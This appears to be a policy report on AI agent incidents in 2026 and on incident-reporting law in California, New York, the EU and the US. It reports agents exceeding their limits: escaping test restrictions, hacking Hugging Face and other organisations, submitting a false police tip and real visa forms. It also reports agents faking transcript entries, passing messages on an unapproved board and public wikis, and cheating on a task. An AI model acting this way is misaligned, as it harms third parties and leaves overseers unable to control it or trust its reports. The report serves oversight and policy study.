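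The three investigators also had more material than they could read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

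The records may not be entirely reliable either. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents faked, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to its systems. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

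OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes the removal.

The fourth group of investigators did not need an invitation. On 11 September, engineers at Parse, a startup, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found that public web services held pieces of code from the attack on Hugging Face. With researchers from Palisade Research and other organisations, they collected and decoded more than 80,000 of these pieces. They informed Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September, and published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI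 agents hacked Hugging Face* (Swarm traces) on 25 September.

Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence and said it already knew of duplicates. It had not known about this collection of links, which had stayed online for more than two months and contained some of the company's access keys. The damage was probably small because Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, but anyone who found the links before then could have tried the keys. Neither Hugging Face nor the company whose agents attacked it had told the public that this evidence existed.

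Public traces are limited evidence. They include scripts for searching Hugging Face's internal messages, but DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* notes that it is unclear which attempts succeeded. The traces also exist only because the agents happened to use public services.

This was the second such discovery by outsiders that month. On 4 September another group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis during a different test. Within hours, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that there were already hints of more affected sites. OpenAI told DT Next that it was reviewing the most serious incidents first and expected the review and the notices to affected organisations to take months.

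### Delays in detection and notice

Hugging Face, which runs a large technical platform, noticed the attack itself. Other victims may not, because most organisations that an AI agent might reach have less capable security teams, and some of the agents' actions look like ordinary use of a website.

On 18 July, five days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to the company's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

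Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, and the two met the next day. Both went public on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic also informed the White House, and described the real-world effect of this and similar incidents as minimal.

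The police had a copy of the tip all along, but their email system had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. After the meeting, they found the original submission in the website's records and the email still in the spam folder, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. Even if an officer had read the message in July, it would not have revealed that an AI model wrote it, because only Anthropic's logs could show that.

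Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so the police would still have waited that long even if Anthropic had called them within an hour of discovering the tip. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would therefore have made little difference here. More frequent checks of the test logs would have helped much more.

Anthropic found its earlier incidents through such a check, a review of more than 141,000 past evaluation runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). On 30 July the company announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incident dated from April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), so the public heard of it at least three months later.

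The evidence for the dates of several other cases is much weaker. Many of these dates appear in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services.

- **Australia.** The article says that OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened, and lists the Medicare portal run by Services Australia among the systems affected. DT Next reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents targeted a different government site, that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The 84 days should be treated as provisional, since the article cites no statement from either side.
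- **Google.** The same article puts Gemini's intrusions into three companies in May and says that Google took about four months to confirm them. That measures the delay before public confirmation. Google may have detected the intrusions, and told the companies, long before.
- **US visa forms.** The article includes State Department forms in its list of targets but gives no dates for the event, its discovery or any notice to the department.

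The article's practical warning holds regardless of these dates. Many organisations delete security logs after 90 days. One that learned of an incident after 81 days, as the Philadelphia police did, would have nine days to save its own evidence. If it learned after four months, the logs would be gone, and it would have to accept the developer's account of what the agent did.

OpenAI's decision to review serious incidents first is sensible, but it means organisations with minor incidents will hear last, when they are least likely to still have logs. A developer could reduce this problem by sending a short preliminary warning as soon as it knows which system an agent contacted, so that the system's owner can keep the logs while the review continues.

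### Why counts of incidents differ

Published counts of AI incidents differ widely, partly because there is no agreed unit. OpenAI describes the events at Hugging Face as one incident. Counting the services where the agents used or broke into somebody's account or systems would give five: Hugging Face and the four others that OpenAI mentioned on 28 July. Counting agents would give about 700, and counting recorded actions would give at least 17,600. Each count is defensible for some purpose. For example, someone studying how often tests get out of control needs the first, while someone warning the victims needs the second.

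| Count or collection | What it counts | How it finds cases | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 44 cases | Misaligned behaviour by AI agents, whether or not it caused harm | Evidence about the major developers' models, including system cards | Behaviour that the developers did not notice or share |
| Company disclosures, about 30 from July to October 2026 | Unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing | The companies' own monitoring and reviews | Cases still under review, and harm from products in ordinary use |
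| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm | Editors group published reports about the same event | Events that nobody has written about |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | Software collects and classifies news stories | Events without news coverage |

METR's cases come from its review of four companies in early 2026. A case could count even if it affected no one outside the company. In one case, from an Anthropic system card, an agent cheated on a task and widened the margin of error to make its answer look plausible. About 25 of the 44 cases involved deception, and five involved actions that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face is not included because it happened after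 the review.

Tallies of company disclosures focus on what agents did without authorisation. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Adding other documented instances brings his tally to more than 80. He does not list the cases, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from additional events and how much from splitting one disclosure into several. Counts also depend on how incidents are defined. He points out that federal guidance from October does not treat an agent's action as a control incident if an attacker's hidden instructions caused it.

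Public databases start from published information. A typical entry in the AI Incident Database, number 1499, concerns a law firm's alleged use of Claude in a lawsuit. It has a date, an editor, two reports and a risk category (false or misleading information). According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect and sort stories from news outlets around the world as they appear. The OECD's monitor can cover more countries and languages than a few editors could.

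Adding these figures would count some events twice and mix very different kinds of event. A tally of agents that escaped their tests would not include the lawsuit, and news outlets rarely report an agent cheating in a laboratory. The false tip in Philadelphia would have been missing from all four collections for most of the summer, because even Anthropic did not know about it.

Trends in these counts are hard to interpret because company disclosures, like press reports, increase when people look harder for incidents. Anthropic's April intrusion entered the record at the end of July, after the company had reviewed its old tests. A chart by date of disclosure would therefore show a jump in July. Charting incidents by the date they happened would put this case in April, but it would still undercount recent months, because some of their incidents would not yet have been discovered.

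Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting both the number of intrusions and the number of test runs. It found three intrusions in about 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, assuming none were missed. This rate is an average over tests that probably varied widely in how much opportunity they gave a model to break into anything.

Companies could produce better figures from their own logs, and METR has urged them to record such incidents systematically, The Decoder reports. In August Representative Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container (its sealed-off working environment). In a second letter, dated 2 September, his office complained that the company had not answered this question or released the logs he had requested.

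OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he also believed it was unprecedented, but could not be sure because reporting such incidents was voluntary.

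## What must developers report by law, and to whom?

US federal law does not require developers to report AI incidents, but California and the European Union already require them to report some incidents to a public body. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The state laws cover fewer incidents than a reader might expect. For example, California officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

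### The laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came before the other state laws, and New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. In the EU, the AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. Signing the Code is optional, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that a company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

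The table describes SB 53 as enacted in September 2025. The New York entries rely on Kodama and Chen and on Kwon and Casper.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same developers, if their models have a link to New York | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and offered in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts them |
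| Incidents to report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents", including major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
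| Recipient | Cal OES, the state's emergency agency; for 24-hour notices, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Routine reports to officials | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments of internal use | The same, plus registration every two years | A safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
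| What the public gets | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model and, from 2027, anonymised yearly information on incidents | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Chiefly a summary of each model's training data |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The 40,000 rented chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold in about a week, compared with 72 days for California's.

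California and the EU differ more in their penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue limit. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million.

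Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the California and New York laws. China required incident reporting before any of the three states did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required it for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

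### What counts as a critical safety incident

A California developer has to report an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
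3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under SB 53, a single incident counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

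All but the last description require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES until the theft had hurt somebody. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the same theft would be reportable within five days. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes weight theft that leads only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the developer must report.

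Members of the public can also send reports to Cal OES, so an organisation that an AI agent has attacked does not have to wait for the developer to report the attack. The agency must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### The test applied to the Hugging Face attack

Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The only description that could still apply is the one about deception, which Arnold and Llerena examined element by element in July.

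The first question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents broke through OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks like cheating. But they may just have used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents' message board and faked transcript entries, which came to light in August, make deception somewhat easier to argue. Still, the fakes appeared to be small experiments, and the message board was not necessarily deceptive just because it was unapproved.

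The law also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The attack took place during an evaluation, ExploitGym, but ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not whether a model will deceive its developer or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

They consider the remaining condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills could make an AI agent more dangerous, but so could almost any other improvement, and an incident with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

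There is a reasonable counterargument, because SB 53's test is whether an incident *demonstrates* greater risk, not whether it did great harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed and escaped their developer's control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of behaviour. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". An official could have decided either way whether the incident met the test.

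California decided that the attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the test is circular. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future risk, until they have the details a report should give them. A developer can therefore decide on its own that an unclear case is not reportable, and the state may never learn about it.

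Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell California very little. A report needs to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company may add information later but does not have to. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August. By then OpenAI had announced its role and Hugging Face had published a detailed timeline.

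New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and the EU Code's five-day deadline on 25 July. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, before both deadlines. A regulator might count from an earlier date, since some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. The EU rules differ more from New York's in what they require after the first notice. Developers that have signed the Code must send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. In these reports, they must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. That would answer many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena say the public announcements left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

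### What the European Commission has learned

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, before announcing them publicly. The Commission had this early notice even though it could not yet enforce the rules, and the officials expected more information from both companies.

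Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report of the attack on Hugging Face but may not require one for future attacks. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. If the unreleased prototype had attacked Hugging Face without the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

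Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They argue that when a developer builds a model into a system and puts that system into service for its own use, the model should count as placed on the market. Most models in serious internal use would then fall under the Act, because staff need to connect them to tools and company systems. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a prototype that a company runs only in tests. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), so the Act's scope now matters in practice. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

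Developers also have to judge how serious an incident is. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Two OpenAI cases show how uncertain this duty is in practice.

One involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits there, using its pages as a noticeboard, and some tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

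In the other case, named after the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesman told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. If companies routinely use informal contact instead of formal reports, the AI Office may still learn what happened, but it won't have consistent records to compare.

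### The AI Office's powers

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

The AI Office can now demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer complies with the Act. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A developer therefore has a reason to cooperate even if its model turns out to be safe.

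On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, in two groups. The first covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. The widely reported figure of 30 companies is therefore not a count of those that had to answer questions about safety.

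These powers have limits. According to Mondaq, the right to inspect a company's premises and interview people there applies to certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model, but not to general-purpose models as such. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office can also demand test results only for models it knows about, so it would first have to learn of a developer's secret prototype in some other way.

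### California's lawsuit

California has used general business law to seek OpenAI's records. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

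On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires the attack to meet SB 53's definition of an incident. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

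Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was hard to imagine OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. OpenAI later published its account of the warnings in May, June and early July, and that account gives the state's argument some support. The court must still decide whether those warnings made this particular attack foreseeable.

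OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general. According to Lecher, Bonta told reporters that OpenAI had not provided detailed information about dozens of other incidents. He put the number of known incidents at 80.

A subpoena and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, logs and test plans that a report under SB 53 would never contain, but they are slow and cover one company that is already under scrutiny. The state could demand information only after it learned of the attack from public announcements, so these tools do little to reveal incidents that developers don't disclose.

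### Models that never leave the company

The prototype in the Hugging Face attack was in internal use, where reporting duties are weakest. Kwon and Casper compared how the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill introduced in September 2025 treat internally used models, and found gaps in all four.

One problem is that it can be unclear when a duty begins. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Use of a model might spread from a handful of researchers to most of the engineering staff within a month, without anyone clearly deciding to deploy it. Developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to outsiders.

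Internal models also change more often than products do, because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then trains further every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though each change looked minor. All the laws let the developer decide which changes are important enough to report. A quarterly summary would eventually cover the new version, but it would not show officials how the model had changed in between.

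Officials may not know that an internal model exists. Under New York's registration requirement, the state will at least know which developers to monitor. California has no such requirement, and neither state will receive a list of the models those developers use internally. In the EU, a developer must send the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

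The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further on paper by letting officials request code, training data and model weights. But they would need to know which company to ask. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying noncompliant models, would have no effect on a model the company never planned to release. A developer could break the rules for years unnoticed unless an employee spoke up.

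SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. Whistleblowers can reveal a single hidden problem, but they are a poor substitute for regular records, because an employee has to recognise the problem and then risk their career to report it.

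### Can an emergency agency assess the summaries?

Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The agency receives these summaries, along with incident reports, through a confidential portal on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

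SB 53 requires a company to summarise "any" assessments it has made, but sets no minimum standard for them. When the bill was before the California State Assembly, an analysis noted that it required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk without prescribing standards for what they disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind can reward a company for testing less.

A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report an AI-driven hack, but judging whether an unreleased model could deceive its overseers or help someone make a biological weapon takes different expertise. Cal OES has started to acquire some of it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since joined the agency.

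Singer and colleagues defend the design of SB 53. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence. The law is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose what they find, while public bodies verify the claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

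So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because Cal OES receives only the summaries, not the test data behind them. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue over them. This discourages outright lies, but it is less useful against accurate but vague summaries, which even an expert at Cal OES could do little with.

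The public will see even less. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may receive incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with combined, anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it reviews. If officials apply the threshold to other cases as they did in the Hugging Face case, the first report could be almost empty, even though the state's attorney general has counted 80 incidents at one company.

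### Narrow or wide triggers

There are good reasons not to make developers report everything. Researchers should know when an agent cheats on an internal task, but if every such case had to be reported within 72 hours, a small state office could receive thousands of reports and overlook the one that needed action. Security staff would also have to write reports when they should be shutting the agents down. A low threshold could discourage companies from searching their old logs as thoroughly as Anthropic did, because every discovery would create a legal duty to report.

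Companies have publicly complained more about conflicting rules than about broad reporting triggers. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with federal and international ones, and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The complaint has some merit, because from January a developer with one serious incident may have to apply two different definitions, meet three deadlines and write to offices in Sacramento, New York and Brussels. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own.

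Arnold and Llerena would require short reports for a wider range of events than long ones. A California incident report takes only a few lines, so they see little reason to limit it to deaths and billion-dollar losses. They would require it for events likely to change what officials believe about AI risk: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. If writing a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

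This deals with most of the problem, but "unexpected" is almost as hard to define as "deceptive", and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could claim to have expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list of reportable events through regulations as it learns which ones matter. A fixed list of concrete events, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would be easier to apply from the start, but it would soon miss new kinds of behaviour.

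OpenAI has moved some way towards the wider view. On 22 August 2026, a month after it announced its role in the attack, the company asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, and to provide stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal security. Engadget calls this a reversal and says OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but SB 53 did not exist then, so Engadget presumably means SB 1047. Diario TI more cautiously describes a change of emphasis, because the letter of August 2025 did not mention SB 53 by name.

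The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it mainly requires companies to monitor their models. Unless the legislature also widens the list of reportable incidents, companies would still decide whom to tell about what they find. The proposal also would not cover every case that outsiders might care about. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police through a public form, without bypassing anyone's security or taking confidential information.

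## What do the US federal government and the UK learn without a reporting law?

Neither the US federal government nor the UK has a general law requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Officials in both countries learn from what companies choose to tell them, tests that companies allow, and information that emerges incidentally under a few older laws. American officials can see some models before release, but the government keeps the terms of that access secret.

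### Older laws that sometimes apply

Several laws written for other purposes can force a disclosure after an AI incident, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare and finance.

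These triggers depend on who suffered a loss, so they miss much of what a safety official would want to know. A break-in that costs a very large company almost nothing may not be material to its investors, even if the model behaved very strangely. Most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The visa forms that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department probably fell outside all of these laws. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent one application in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed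 none of the applications and reported no damage to its systems. It learned what had happened because Anthropic told it on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

Federal agencies can also investigate companies under general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. This argument may be difficult to make in hacking cases, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party when an AI agent acts on its own. Either agency would first have to learn of the incident.

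In autumn 2026, Congress was considering more direct reporting duties. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Who receives what in Washington

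Each federal body receives the information that suits its older job.

| Body | Its job | What it receives about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, part of the standards institute NIST in the Commerce Department | Tests frontier models and writes voluntary guidance | Models that developers agree to share; voluntary reports of incidents and near misses |
| Super Intelligence Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA) | AI security, within an intelligence agency | The same voluntary reports |
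| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure | Reports of cybersecurity incidents, some of them required by law |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department | Export controls | Licence applications and reports on advanced chips |
| FTC and Justice Department | Consumer protection and law enforcement | Evidence from investigations, but no routine safety reports |
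| Super Intelligence Force, at the White House | Coordinates AI policy and advises the president | What companies tell it, including incidents since October 2026 |

CAISI has the broadest technical role but few ways to get information. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants evaluators to work inside and alongside the labs. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) says that the original team had neither the funding nor the access to do this, and that the gap had not closed by August. Two months later, METR, a private nonprofit, got desks at Anthropic.

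President Trump announced the newest of these bodies, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Its demands still have some force because the FTC can take companies to court.

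At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

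Kupor has said that the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance. The voluntary White House accord that AI executives signed in September calls for internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, but not for verification by officials. The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Neither article mentions a duty to send the audits to a federal agency.

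### Early access on secret terms

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order says that it does not create a licensing requirement. Taylor writes that a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models are "covered", so outsiders cannot tell which ones the order applies to. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the NSA and CAISI do the testing, but it is a software company's blog post and a weak source for this.

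The government can also restrict a model that worries it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, whatever the order says. Developers therefore have a strong reason to accept an invitation to share a model. But export controls don't give officials a regular flow of safety records, and officials can't use them to restrict a model they have never heard of.

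The White House decided not to publish the framework's updated terms. Londoño (2026) criticises that decision in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He cites an Axios report that the government would not say which companies the framework covers, how it judges models or which "trusted partners" get early access. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

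Londoño mainly argues that an outside evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody knows the criteria or the evaluators, an approval could reflect political favour or a missed flaw, and a refusal could be equally arbitrary. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage once the government had approved its model. Independent researchers can't help answer these questions because they have nothing to check.

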